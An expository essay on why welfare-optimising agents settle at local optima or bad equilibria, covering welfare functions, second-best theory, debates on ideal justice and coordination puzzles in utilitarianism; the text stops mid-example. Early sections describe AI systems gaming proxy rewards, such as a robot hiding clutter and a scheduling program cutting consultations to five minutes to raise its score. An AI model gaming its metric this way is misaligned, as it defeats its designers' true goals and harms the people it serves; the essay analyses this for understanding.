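# Local Optima and Unintended Equilibria in Agents That Optimise Welfare

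## What is an unintended outcome when the goal is welfare?

An agent that optimises welfare is a program, person or institution that chooses actions to raise some measure of how well people are doing. Examples include a tax authority, software that allocates hospital beds, and a language model trained on users' ratings. Such an agent may work as designed and still settle on an outcome its designers did not want. It may stop searching too soon, get stuck in a pattern with other agents that none of them can break alone, or find the true maximum of a measure that was wrong from the start. Welfare economists, game theorists and machine-learning researchers have each studied parts of this problem, often under different names.

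An outcome is unintended when the designers did not want it and could have had a better one, judged by their original goal. The second condition matters because some bad outcomes are unavoidable. A clinic with twenty appointments and thirty patients will turn ten people away whatever software it uses, so nobody should blame the software.

### Policies, rewards and proxies

A policy is a rule that gives an agent an action, or odds over several actions, for each situation. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward), and shifts its policy towards the actions that earned more. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug, with positive rewards for bringing it closer to the sink and negative ones for breaking it. Because the policy changes in small steps, the agent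 mostly compares its current behaviour with slight variations and never searches through every possible policy.

The true objective is what the designers want improved, whether or not anyone can measure it. For the owner of a cleaning robot, it is a clean house with everything in its place. A proxy is a metric that the agent optimises instead. Dharna and colleagues point out that if the proxy is the amount of visible clutter, the robot may hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. This is specification gaming, which means satisfying the stated objective while defeating its purpose.

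Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a reward misspecified whenever the proxy fails to rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective. So when the agent chooses between outcomes that are certain, a proxy can get every number wrong and do no harm if it gets the order right. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) allows that a single score may capture the order perfectly for a particular task. For most tasks, though, nobody knows how to write that score down. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, mention two proxies commonly used to train language models: tests that check code on only some of the inputs it will meet, and graders that check the answer to a mathematics problem but not the steps.

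### Three ways to combine well-being

When the goal is welfare there is a further step, because several people are involved and what suits one may not suit another. A welfare function is a rule that turns the well-being of several individuals into one number or ranking for the group. Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, a textbook chapter, singles out three:

- the utilitarian function, which adds everyone's well-being together;
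- the egalitarian function, which looks only at the minimum, the well-being of the worst-off person (a refined version breaks ties by looking at the next worst-off, and so on);
- the Nash function, which multiplies everyone's well-being together.

Take two people, Ann and Ben, and two ways of dividing something between them.

| Allocation | Ann | Ben | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
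| A | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |

The sum ranks A first, while the minimum and the product rank B first. If A gave Ben 2 instead of 1, the product would rank A first (18 against 16), but the minimum would still rank B first. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) places the product between Jeremy Bentham's sum and John Rawls's minimum for roughly this reason, because the product allows some inequality in exchange for a larger total.

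All of this rests on the strong assumption that Ann's 4 and Ben's 4 mean the same thing. Suppose Ben's numbers came from a scale ten times as fine, so that A gives him 10 and B gives him 40. Nothing about Ben has changed, but the sum is now higher for B (44 against 19) and the minimum is now higher for A (9 against 4). Only the product keeps its ranking (160 for B against 90 for A), because rescaling one person's numbers multiplies every product by the same factor. Moulin thinks comparing people is reasonable for some quantities, such as the distance from home to a fire station, and hopeless for others, such as the taste for a piece of cake.

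The product and the minimum share a weakness. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) notes that if one person is at zero, both are zero, whatever happens to everybody else. The sum doesn't have this problem, but it is the same whether half the people have 1 and half have 0 or everyone has 0.5.

Which function is right seems to depend on what the numbers stand for. Moulin imagines a fitness room with a shared radio, five stations, and members who each like exactly one of them. Maximising the sum means playing the most popular station all day. Maximising the minimum gives every station a fifth of the time, however few fans it has. Maximising the product gives each station time in proportion to its number of fans, which most people find fair. Moulin then changes the story to five sinking boats and a rescuer who can reach only one. Almost anyone would go to the fullest boat, which is the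 choice that maximises the sum. If instead the five stations carry news from the members' five home towns, equal time looks best.

The three functions can agree on which outcome is best. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, built 1,535 two-player scenarios on six classic games and found that the three functions pick the same best outcome in 90% of the scenarios. But all six games treat the two players symmetrically, which leaves less room for conflict between the functions than when a planner divides something scarce among people with different needs.

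A system also needs a welfare metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for welfare and that a designer trains or tells the system to raise. Mistakes can enter through the figures for each person or through the rule that combines them.

### Where optimisation comes to rest

A local optimum is a state that no small change or single permitted change can improve, even though a more distant state is better. For example, a bus timetable is at a local optimum if moving any one bus would lengthen the average wait, but redrawing the whole timetable could shorten it. The global optimum is the best state of all, which in this example is the possible timetable with the shortest average wait.

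Several agents can also get stuck in a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no agent gains, by its own objective, from changing its choice alone. The textbook case is the prisoner's dilemma. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through it with numbers. Two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so both defect, and their total is 2 when it could have been 6. Mutual cooperation is also better by the minimum payoff (3 against 1) and by the product of the payoffs (9 against 1).

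A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, such as the move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Moulin describes it as a change that would pass by unanimous consent. Checking that no Pareto improvement remains is a weak test of whether things are going well, because giving everything to one person typically passes it, since nobody else can gain unless that person loses.

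An equilibrium is unintended when the designers did not want it and it is worse, by the true objective, than an attainable alternative. The stag hunt shows how this can happen even when the good outcome is also an equilibrium, which it is not in the prisoner's dilemma. Two hunters who go after a stag together get 4 each, a hunter who goes for hare gets 3 regardless, and one who goes for the stag alone gets 1. Both would rather hunt the stag together, and doing so is an equilibrium. But both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who expects the other to go for hare does best to do the same. Economists use the price of anarchy to measure how many times worse the worst equilibrium can be than the best outcome.

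Nash equilibrium and the Nash welfare function are both named after the mathematician John Nash, but they are separate ideas. The equilibrium describes where choices settle, while the welfare function ranks outcomes by the product of people's well-being. An equilibrium can also maximise Nash welfare. In *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) prove that this happens under certain conditions when people, such as drivers seeking a place in a priority lane, bid for a shared resource with tokens they cannot trade. The product maximised in their result is that of people's long-run well-being.

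### Five causes in one clinic network

Imagine a regional health service that uses a program to schedule its appointments. The service wants its patients to be healthier, but the program's score is the number of patients who see a doctor within two weeks of asking. Every night, the program revises the schedule to raise that score. This could go wrong for at least five reasons.

1. The search stops early. The program swaps two appointments at a time and keeps the swaps that raise the score, so it settles on a book that no single swap improves, although moving all the physiotherapy to one site would free many more slots.
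2. No agent can improve matters alone. Each clinic runs its own copy of the program, and a shared waiting list would help them all, but a clinic that joins the list by itself only gets double bookings, so none of them joins.
3. The metric omits part of welfare. The score counts visits and ignores what happens in them, so the program fills the day with five-minute slots and the long consultations that chronically ill patients need disappear.
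4. People adapt to the policy. The program gives early slots to patients who report severe pain; patients notice, more of them report severe pain, and the reports no longer pick out the urgent cases.
5. The welfare function's own maximum is unwanted. Suppose the service could measure every patient's health perfectly and told the program to maximise the sum: it might give no appointments at all to a few patients with conditions that take many hours to treat, because those hours do more good elsewhere.

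Elokda and colleagues connect the inflated pain reports to a theorem that Hylland proved in 1980. It concerns a one-off choice among three or more allocations, without money. If a rule never misses a chance to help someone without harming anyone else, and honesty is always each person's best strategy, then the rule must amount to drawing a name at random and giving that person what they want most. A rule that responds to reported urgency instead gives everyone a reason to claim the maximum. The theorem does not cover people who come back repeatedly, as patients do, and the token scheme relies on these repeated visits.

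An incomplete metric and an unwanted maximum are easy to confuse, because in both cases the program follows its instructions well and patients suffer as a result. Better measurement helps only with the incomplete metric. If the service starts recording how patients fare after their visits, five-minute slots will score somewhat lower. More recording won't help the patients whom the sum leaves out, because the data about them were already correct. To help them, the service would have to change the welfare function, which has its own risks. If the program instead maximised the welfare of the worst-off patient, it might spend hours on the single sickest patient even if each hour barely helped.

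### Why more optimisation is not a general cure

A manager who sees that patients are doing badly may ask for a better optimiser, with more computing time and a wider search. That could help if the search stopped early, since a program that can move hundreds of appointments at once might find the physiotherapy plan. A stall also doesn't prove that the metric is wrong. Shang and colleagues prove that a standard method for training language models can stay near mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time even when the reward is exactly the true one, because the method reinforces answers the model already gives often and does little to reinforce a rare excellent one. Their proof covers a simplified model with a single input, but their controlled experiments support it.

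In the waiting-list case, extra effort by each clinic changes nothing because every clinic is already making its best response to the others. To improve the outcome, the clinics would have to change their behaviour together.

With an incomplete metric, more optimisation usually makes things worse, often after making them better for a while. Patients benefit at first from being seen sooner, and the program turns to five-minute visits only once it has used up the easier ways of raising its score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which a higher proxy reward means a strictly lower true reward. It cites a 2023 experiment in which Gao and colleagues used a second, fixed reward model in place of human judges to supply the "true" reward, which rose and then fell as training moved a language model further from its starting point. Researchers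 call this weakening of the link between proxy and true objective the Goodhart effect. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the problem. Unless the designers put an astronomical amount of information into the proxy, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises it will do worse than one that ignores it, while a suitably constrained agent can still improve on the present. More optimisation does not always do harm, because harm requires both a gap in the metric and an optimiser able to exploit it, and some gaps are harmless.

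When patients adapt to the rankings, a faster program may only speed up the cycle in which it refits its rankings to this month's complaints while patients adjust to last month's rankings. If the maximum is itself an unwanted outcome, a perfect optimiser will produce that outcome.

One cause can also hide another. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) observed in *Specification gaming* that a poor learning algorithm may miss an intricate loophole that a very good one finds, and so may end up closer to what the designer meant. The clinic's program could have an incomplete metric for years without anyone noticing, because its search is too weak to discover the five-minute visit. If the health service then buys a stronger program to fix the stalled search, the score will rise, but patients' health may get worse.

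## Why can gradual improvement stop short of the best outcome?

A planner is an agent that sets rules, taxes or allocations for others. If it improves things one step at a time, it can end up far from the best outcome, even with the right welfare function, perfect data and nobody working against it.

The simplest method of this kind is hill-climbing. The planner calculates the welfare of every state it can reach with one permitted change, moves to the best of them if it is better than the current state, and repeats. It stops when no permitted change would increase welfare. Suppose seven policies are arranged in a row, with welfare 2, 5, 3, 1, 4, 8 and 6, and the planner can move one place at a time. It ends at the policy with welfare 5 if it starts at any of the first three, and at the policy with welfare 8 if it starts at any of the other four. Each of these groups is a basin of attraction,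 the set of starting points from which a search ends at a given peak.

Whether a state is a local optimum depends on which steps are permitted. If the planner in this example could jump four places, it would go straight from the policy worth 5 to the one worth 8. The policy worth 5 would then no longer be a local optimum, even though its welfare would be the same.

Some problems have no such traps. Welfare is concave if a policy partway between two others always produces at least the corresponding weighted average of their welfare. A small move towards any better policy then raises welfare, so a planner who can make small moves in any direction won't get stuck short of the best outcome.

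A fixed overhead can make welfare non-concave, so that a small change lowers it even though a larger one would raise it. Suppose the clinics from the earlier example could open a shared physiotherapy site that takes 30 staff hours a week to run and saves half an hour for each patient who moves there. Moving one patient loses 29.5 hours, moving 60 breaks even, and moving 100 saves 20 hours. A planner that moves patients one at a time, and only when the move helps, will never open the site. Reforms that depend on each other have a similar effect. Electronic prescribing works only if doctors can send prescriptions and pharmacies can receive them. If setting up each half lowers welfare by 1 and the working system raises it by 5, either half alone gives a net change of −1, while both together give +3.

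### A polluting monopoly

Reforms can also interfere with each other even when there is a sound argument for each. Suppose a single firm makes a polluting product and sells Q units at a price of P = 10 − Q. Each unit costs the firm 2 to make and causes harm worth 3 to people nearby. Welfare is the value of the units to buyers, minus the cost of making them, minus the harm. This equals 5Q − Q²/2, which is highest at 5 units.

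The government is considering two reforms. It could open the market to competition, which drives the price down to the firms' cost, or it could tax each unit by 3, so that producers pay for the harm they do. The tax revenue stays within society, so it does not change total welfare.

| Policy | Output | Price | Value minus production cost | Harm | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no tax | 4 | 6 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
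| Competition only | 8 | 2 | 32 | 24 | 8 |
| Tax only | 2.5 | 7.5 | 16.875 | 7.5 | 9.375 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 27.5 | 15 | 12.5 |

A polluting monopoly that isn't taxed for its pollution has an incentive to produce too much, but it also holds output down to keep its price up. These two effects nearly cancel. Taxing the pollution or ending the monopoly makes things worse if done alone, while doing both makes things better. The untaxed monopoly is therefore a local optimum for a government that passes one reform at a time.

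The answer here also depends on which steps are permitted. If the government could adjust the tax a little in either direction, it would find that lowering it below zero raises welfare. With a subsidy of 2 per unit, the monopolist makes 5 units and welfare reaches 12.5 without any competition. Subsidising this polluter helps because it was making too little, even after counting the harm from its pollution.

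Asch and Seneca showed that charging a monopolist for the full harm it causes can raise or lower welfare, depending on how large the harm is compared with the gap between the firm's price and its cost. *Effluent taxation in monopoly markets* extends this result. In the example, the gap is 4, so a small tax would raise welfare if the harm were above 4 per unit. A tax equal to the whole harm would be better than no tax only if the harm were above about 5.3.

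The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general version in 1956, the theory of the second best. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, goes through the proof. Let F be welfare as a function of the amounts of n goods, and let G = 0 describe what the economy can produce. Write Fᵢ for the extra welfare from slightly more of good i, and Gᵢ for how much of the economy's productive capacity that uses up. At the best allocation, every good satisfies

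Fᵢ / Fₙ = Gᵢ / Gₙ

In words, the rate at which people would willingly swap good i for good n equals the rate at which producers can turn one into the other. Now suppose something prevents this for good 1, so that F₁/Fₙ is stuck at k times G₁/Gₙ, with k different from 1. Maximising again with that as an added constraint gives

Fᵢ / Fₙ = (Gᵢ / Gₙ) × (1 + μHᵢ/βGᵢ) / (1 + μHₙ/βGₙ)

Here Hᵢ measures how a little more of good i affects the broken condition, while β and μ are the weights on the production limit and the broken condition in the solution. The old rule still holds for good i only if the last fraction equals 1. Wiens notes that this requires restrictive "separability" assumptions (roughly, that the goods do not interact), and that it would be surprising if these held in an economy with thousands of products. So once one condition for the best outcome fails, meeting the others is in general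 no longer the right goal, even if it is possible.

Lipsey and Lancaster considered an obstacle that nobody can remove. A government that passes one reform at a time faces the same problem temporarily, because whatever it has not yet reformed is an obstacle.

Some evidence suggests that the effect is large in a real industry. Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2013), in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, fitted a model of American cement makers to 25 years of data and simulated several carbon policies. Cement is a concentrated industry, and coastal producers also compete with imports that the policy would not cover. Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions* gives the results of the version published in 2016. If a ton of carbon does $45 of harm, the best tax is only $15 a ton in inland markets and $5 on the coasts. Adding a tax on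 the carbon in imports raises the best coastal tax to $25, so here too one reform changes the right size of another.

These are simulations of policies that nobody had tried, and the cement industry may be unusual. Wallace Oates and Diana Strassmann argued in 1984 that the gains from pollution taxes would usually be much larger than the losses from market power. But foreign competition can't easily explain the inland figure, since imports rarely reach inland markets.

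### Should reformers aim at the ideal?

Political philosophers have had a similar argument about justice. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Amartya Sen argued that reformers need to compare the options open to them and do not need a theory of the perfectly just society. In an example that openDemocracy repeats, knowing that Everest is taller than both Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley does not help decide which of those two is taller. Closeness to the ideal is also an unreliable guide. Sen observed that someone who prefers red wine to white may still prefer white to a mixture of the two, even though the mixture is closer to red.

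John Simmons replied to Sen in 2010 that the purpose of reform is to reach full justice eventually, and that a society that only makes changes that improve on its current state may get stuck at a local optimum short of that goal. Wiens (2017), in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, calls this perhaps the most acclaimed reply to Sen.

The monopoly example partly supports both Simmons and Sen. A government that compares only single reforms stays at 12, as Simmons feared. However, Sen's argument does not limit the comparison to single reforms. If the government can pass both reforms at once, it can choose the package by comparing 12.5 with 12. Simmons's objection applies when the better state is several steps away and the intermediate steps are worse. Even then, knowing the ideal is not enough, because a government that moved towards it by introducing the tax alone would lower welfare.

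Gerald Gaus turned the mountain metaphor into a formal model in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). Each possible society has a height, which is its score for justice, and a position, which depends on how similar its institutions are to those of other societies. If the landscape has a single peak, climbing is enough and, as Sen argued, no ideal is needed. If it is so rugged that neighbouring societies have unrelated scores, an ideal is useful only to people who can judge every society with great precision. Gaus concluded that an ideal is needed as a guide only on landscapes between these extremes, where neighbouring societies have related scores but there are several peaks.

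In a reply to critics, Gaus (2018) illustrates what he calls the Choice, a dilemma between making a society more just now and moving it closer to the ideal. In his example, a society leaves public goods to a bureaucracy and leaves private goods, incomes and jobs to the market. It scores 50 for justice. Its ideal, which scores 100, keeps the market for private goods but decides public goods, incomes and jobs by democratic vote. Putting only public goods to a vote would move the society closer to the ideal, but its score might fall to 40 because the rich could dominate the voting while incomes remain unequal. Having a bureaucracy set incomes might raise the score to 60, but would move the society away from the ideal.

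If the move to 40 led to 100 with probability p and otherwise left society at 40, a reformer who cared only about the average final score would take it when p was above one third. Gaus's main objection is that nobody can know p. People can predict how societies much like their own would work, but about very different ones they have, in Gaus's phrase, only "hunches, hopes and dreams". A society will also probably revise its ideal as it gets closer to it. Gaus therefore preferred an open society in which people with different views of justice explore and learn from one another.

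Gaus thinks the Choice is almost certain to arise once many institutions affect each other. He cites fieldwork by Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who found that the rules making up real institutions depend heavily on one another. This is good evidence that institutions interact, but interaction does not always create a trap. For example, two reforms that each help alone, and help even more together, interact strongly, yet adopting them one at a time still improves things at each step.

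The Choice also depends on how people measure similarity. In Gaus's example, today's society and the one with bureaucratic incomes each differ from the ideal in three of four institutions, so by a simple count the move to 60 leads neither towards the ideal nor away from it. Gaus accepts that the move would be a step forward if the same societies were arranged differently, and he draws on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page to explain why having different arrangements can be useful. A group whose members see different societies as neighbours is stuck only where every member is stuck. However, people who see the world very differently may not understand or believe each other's proposals.

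Wiens objects that Gaus's model takes the justice scores as given and so leaves out the reasoning that would justify calling a society ideal. Gaus replies that he left it out deliberately so that the model could cover every theory of the ideal, whatever its values. Wiens also thinks that an ideal could usefully show what a local improvement gives up, even to someone who then chooses the local improvement. In *Na cestě k ideálu*, Dufek and Mencl (2021) contrast Gaus with David Estlund, who regards finding the ideal as a leading goal of philosophy in its own right. If it is, the difficulty of reaching the ideal is no objection to trying to find it.

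In *Social Reform in a Complex World* (2020), Jacob Barrett accepts much of Gaus's case against ideals. But Barrett doesn't think it is enough to fix one injustice at a time, because the fixes may interact and set back justice in the long run. The monopoly example supports this view, since each reform fixes a real fault but lowers welfare.

### Ways off a local peak

A search can restart from a different point. If one starting point in ten leads to the best peak, 22 random starts have about a 90% chance of including at least one that does. This takes little computing time for software that plans on a computer. The clinics' program could try thousands of starting schedules overnight, and patients would see only the best result, but a country can't restart from a random set of institutions.

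Larger steps are more realistic, but the number of options grows quickly with the size of the step. With 20 policies that are each on or off, there are 20 single changes, 190 pairs and 4,845 sets of four. Someone has to predict the effect of each, and predictions usually get worse as the change gets bigger. Larger steps are needed most on a rugged landscape. In the extreme case, where the scores of neighbouring combinations are unrelated, a combination is better than all 20 of its neighbours with probability 1/21, so about 50,000 of the roughly one million combinations are local optima.

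A search can also accept temporary losses. Simulated annealing, a standard computer method, always accepts an improvement and accepts a loss of size L with probability e^(−L/T), where T is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers. In the monopoly example, it would accept the fall from 12 to 9.375 about 7% of the time at T = 1 and about 0.5% of the time at T = 0.5. The search therefore moves around more at first and settles as T falls.

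When a real society searches this way, people live through those losses. Suppose the figures in the table are yearly. A government that brings in the tax a year before competition loses 2.625 in that year and then gains 0.5 a year, so it takes more than five years to break even. If competition comes first, breaking even takes eight years. If the second reform never passes, the loss is permanent. A single authority that controls both reforms can avoid the loss by passing them together. If separate agents control them, the same loss can keep everyone in a bad equilibrium.

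The people harmed by a reform may not be the people who benefit from it. With both reforms in place, the total gain is 0.5, but the monopolist's profit falls from 16 to zero, so the owner has a strong reason to resist. Over longer periods, the people who lose may die before the benefits arrive. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) raises the case of a more just society that would require sacrificing one generation for later ones. Maximising the sum of welfare over time could justify that sacrifice, while a rule that protects the worst-off might forbid it.

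Small trials limit the damage from changes that fail. Gaus compares the problem to that of a manufacturer that has most research teams improve the current product and a few work on radical alternatives. *Social Experimentation in an Unjust World* (Barrett and Buchanan, 2023) argues that social experiments can reduce uncertainty about which goals are worth pursuing as well as how to reach them. It also warns that an experiment may not produce the relevant information, and that the most informative experiments may never take place. Experiments are even less likely to produce the relevant information when reforms depend on each other. A town that tries electronic prescriptions without equipping its pharmacies will correctly record that this half of the reform fails on its own, but the result will be misleading about the whole reform.

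## Can agents who all pursue the common good settle on a bad outcome?

Agents that all want exactly the same thing can still get stuck in a bad outcome when different agents control reforms that help only if adopted together.

In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) gives an example with only two agents, Whiff and Poof. Each has a button and decides whether to push it, and neither can influence the other. Each number is the value of the resulting state of the world.

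| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

According to act utilitarianism, an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences. Suppose neither agent pushes. If Whiff alone pushed, the value would fall from 6 to 0, so Whiff acts rightly by not pushing. The same goes for Poof. Both agents satisfy act utilitarianism, yet the world is worth 6 when it would be worth 10 if both pushed.

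Both agents also satisfy act utilitarianism if both push. We therefore cannot infer the outcome from the fact that both acted rightly, which is why Regan calls the theory "indeterminate".

### Equilibria as local optima

Whiff and Poof are playing a common-interest game, in which every agent receives the same payoff, which here is the value of the world. In any such game, the Nash equilibria are exactly the local optima of welfare, meaning the outcomes that no agent can improve by changing only their own action.

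The proof is short. Let s be a combination of choices, one for each agent, and let W(s) be the resulting welfare, which is also every agent's payoff. Write (t, s₋ᵢ) for the same combination except that agent i chooses t. Then s is a Nash equilibrium if

W(t, s₋ᵢ) ≤ W(s) for every agent i and every choice t open to i,

because no agent then gains by changing alone. But this also means that no change by a single agent raises welfare, which is the definition of a local optimum under one-agent changes. The two definitions amount to the same condition, so the same states satisfy both.

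The best outcome overall is always an equilibrium, because no change improves on it. Agents who each maximise welfare can therefore stay at the best outcome, but they may not reach it. If they take turns, and each changes its action only when this raises welfare, they are hill-climbing and may stop at a poor local optimum. If they are learning, the outcome they settle on depends partly on how they learn.

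Moving from a poor equilibrium to a better outcome requires at least two agents to change what they do. A planner who controlled both buttons would not be stuck at 6, because the planner could push both in a single step.

### Did Whiff or Poof do anything wrong?

The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that rational people of goodwill who know this about each other will choose the best combination of actions as if they had agreed on it. Regan accepts that pushing is in some sense the obvious thing to do, but denies that act utilitarianism makes it obvious. If Poof doesn't push, Whiff does best by not pushing either, even if Whiff had good reason to expect Poof to push.

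A related argument from symmetry is that Whiff and Poof are in identical positions, so whatever is right for one must be right for the other, and if they have to act alike they should both push. Regan tests this argument on a different game, worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one pushes and 0 if neither does. By the same reasoning, both should push. But if Poof pushes, Whiff can raise the value from 3 to 4 by not pushing. Act utilitarianism can therefore require agents in identical positions to act differently.

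Peter Singer and others have suggested giving each agent credit for a share of what the group achieves, instead of counting only the difference the agent makes. Regan shows that this can go badly wrong. Suppose at least 60 people out of 100 must take part to produce a benefit worth 50, and anyone who stays out produces 1 unit alone. If 59 are taking part, the next person would get credit for 50/60 of a unit by joining. That is less than 1, so under this rule the person should stay out, even though joining would produce the whole 50.

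Act utilitarians can also accept the outcome and deny that it counts against their theory. They can argue that neither Whiff nor Poof acted wrongly, because neither could have produced 10 alone, and that a theory of right action for individuals need not be judged by what groups fail to do. Regan agrees that anyone who satisfies act utilitarianism produces the best consequences they can in their circumstances, and that this is a reasonable thing to demand of a theory. But Regan thinks it is also reasonable to demand that if everyone satisfies a theory, the group produces the best consequences it can, and act utilitarianism does not guarantee this.

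This dispute is partly about what a moral theory is for. Someone who built Whiff and Poof to get 10 would still be dissatisfied with a lower result, even if neither agent had done anything wrong.

### Co-operative utilitarianism

Regan calls a theory adaptable if the agents who satisfy it, however many there are, always produce the best consequences they can as a group, given what everyone else does. He proves that no theory can be adaptable if it requires only that agents perform certain acts.

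Suppose Whiff and Poof each have a button, and Poof doesn't push. An adaptable theory must then require Whiff not to push, because pushing would produce 0 and not pushing would produce 6. By the same reasoning, it must require Poof not to push if Whiff doesn't. So if neither pushes, both satisfy the theory, yet together they get 6 instead of the 10 they would get if both pushed. The theory therefore isn't adaptable after all.

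Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, gets around this by requiring certain attitudes and beliefs as well as acts. Each agent should:

1. be ready to take part in a joint attempt to produce the best consequences;
2. identify the other agents who are willing and able to take part;
3. work out what everyone else is doing, or would do in response;
4. find the best plan for the group of co-operators, given the behaviour of the others;
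5. carry out their own part of that plan.

If Whiff and Poof both do this correctly, they recognise each other as co-operators and push. If Poof is unwilling to co-operate, Whiff realises this and doesn't push, so the outcome is worth 6. An agent who finds no partners does what act utilitarianism requires, which Regan calls "co-operating with the empty class".

The hard part is identifying the partners. Whether Poof is a suitable partner depends partly on whether Poof regards Whiff as one, which depends on what Poof thinks Whiff believes, and so on without end. Regan doesn't require agents to hold infinitely many beliefs. They need only share some basic correct beliefs about the situation and each other, and hold no false ones at any later step. But if each wrongly believed the other was unwilling to cooperate, neither would push. Regan therefore has to show that two agents who both satisfy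 the theory can't exclude each other in this way, and devotes a difficult chapter and an appendix to doing so.

Even if the argument succeeds, the guarantee depends partly on what counts as satisfying the theory. Agents who try to follow the theory but misjudge each other may still end up at 6.

Portmore (2013), in *Consequentialism and Coordination Problems*, makes two further objections to co-operative utilitarianism. The first is that some agents can't form the beliefs it requires, and nobody can have a duty to do something impossible. An infant, for example, might be able to push a button but not to understand a joint plan. The second is that following the procedure could have terrible side effects. In an example Portmore adapts from Regan, a mad telepath will blow up a department store, or perhaps the world, if an agent reasons as the theory requires, and the theory still requires that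 reasoning. Regan was willing to accept this because he believed that any theory able to deal with the buttons would have trouble with some such telepath.

Portmore tries to do better by asking when an agent should treat someone else's behaviour as fixed. A driver stuck behind a slow truck may need to accelerate and change lanes at the same moment. It would be silly for the driver to decide against accelerating on the grounds that their hands will hold the wheel straight, because the driver controls both hands and feet. But an agent whose partner will never push should treat that as fixed, like the path of a hurricane, and plan around it.

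In Portmore's version of the buttons, the letter C appears on the forehead of anyone who wants to co-operate. Coop wants to, and will push only if the other agent does too. Uncoop doesn't want to, so Coop won't push, and act utilitarianism then requires Uncoop not to push either. Portmore objects that Uncoop could bring about the best outcome by coming to want to co-operate and pushing, since Coop would see the C and push as well. Portmore holds that people's most basic duty is to have the attitudes they have good reason to have, and that their duties to act follow from what they would do if they had those attitudes. The value of co-operating is a good reason to want to co-operate, so on this view Uncoop should want to, and should push.

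This result depends heavily on Coop being able to see from the sign what Uncoop wants. Otherwise, a change of heart by Uncoop would not make Coop push, and the pair would remain at 6.

### The Altruist's Dilemma

Hayward, in *Doing Our “Best”?*, finds a similar problem in the choice between charity and politics. Henry, a new graduate, wants to do as much good as possible and consults an organisation that advises altruists. Its advisers agree that certain political reforms would be extremely valuable, but point out that the reforms need many campaigners, who are unlikely to come forward. They therefore recommend that Henry earn a high salary and donate to effective charities.

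Henry then realises that many like-minded graduates have received the same advice. If they had all gone into politics, the reforms would probably have succeeded. The campaigners are missing because everyone reasoned as Henry did. Hayward calls this the Altruist's Dilemma.

In a two-person version, agents who don't know what the other will do can sometimes solve the problem by guessing. Suppose they produce 20 if both choose option 1, 10 if both choose option 2, and nothing if their choices differ. An agent who gives the other's choices equal odds expects 10 from option 1 and 5 from option 2, so both choose option 1. Hayward points out that the same reasoning can lead to a bad outcome when success takes many people. Suppose ten graduates must all campaign to win a reform worth 200, and each could instead do 1 unit of good through charity. If each gives every other graduate a 1 in 2 chance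 of campaigning, independently of the rest, the chance that all nine campaign is 1 in 512. Campaigning is then worth about 0.4 on average, so all ten choose charity and produce 10 instead of 200.

Defenders of this approach to charity, such as Brian Berkey, reply that if political reform is the best way to do good, their principles already recommend it, and the mistake would lie in how people apply them. Hayward answers that the best option for each graduate depends on what the others will do, which depends on what they think the principles recommend. The advisers can't solve this problem by telling everyone to campaign, because Henry and the others follow advice only when they can see that it is right.

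Hayward concludes that people also have "team reasons", which are reasons to do their part in the best outcome the group could bring about. Game theorists such as Michael Bacharach have used a similar idea to explain how players can choose the better equilibrium. Team reasons favour campaigning whether or not others do. But if too few others act on them, Henry will waste a career. Deciding whether to follow team reasons is therefore another coordination problem, as Hayward acknowledges.

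Hayward answers that both kinds of reason are fundamental and that society should bring them into line. Norms, solidarity and sanctions can make people co-operate by default, and once Henry can expect others to campaign, act utilitarianism also recommends campaigning. Much like Regan's solution, this one depends on people having a reliable way to know who else will do their part.

### When selfish agents would do better

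In *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare*, Corts (2006) uses a simple game-theoretic model to show that selfish agents sometimes achieve higher total welfare than altruistic ones. Altruism can create coordination problems that selfish agents don't have. Even without a coordination problem, people who care somewhat about others but more about themselves can end up with lower total welfare than selfish people would.

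Altruism can create a coordination problem. Suppose two households share an old boiler that costs 3 a day to run, and could use a new one that costs 1 a day. Each boiler costs the same however many households use it, and its users split the cost equally. A selfish household would switch even if it did so alone, because it would pay 1 instead of 1.5, and the other would then follow. Fully altruistic households care about the total cost. If only one switched, both boilers would be running and the total would rise from 3 to 4. So neither switches, although the total would fall to 1 if both did.

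Partial altruism can do harm in a different way. Ann decides whether to lend her car to Ben, who rents a room from her. At the same time, Ben decides whether to take a job in town or a better one far away, which he can reach only by car. If he takes the distant job but doesn't get the car, he earns nothing and can't pay his rent. Each cell gives Ann's well-being and then Ben's.

| | Ben works in town | Ben works far away |
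|---|---|---|
| Ann keeps the car | 8, 4 | 3, 0 |
| Ann lends the car | 7, 7 | 0, 11 |

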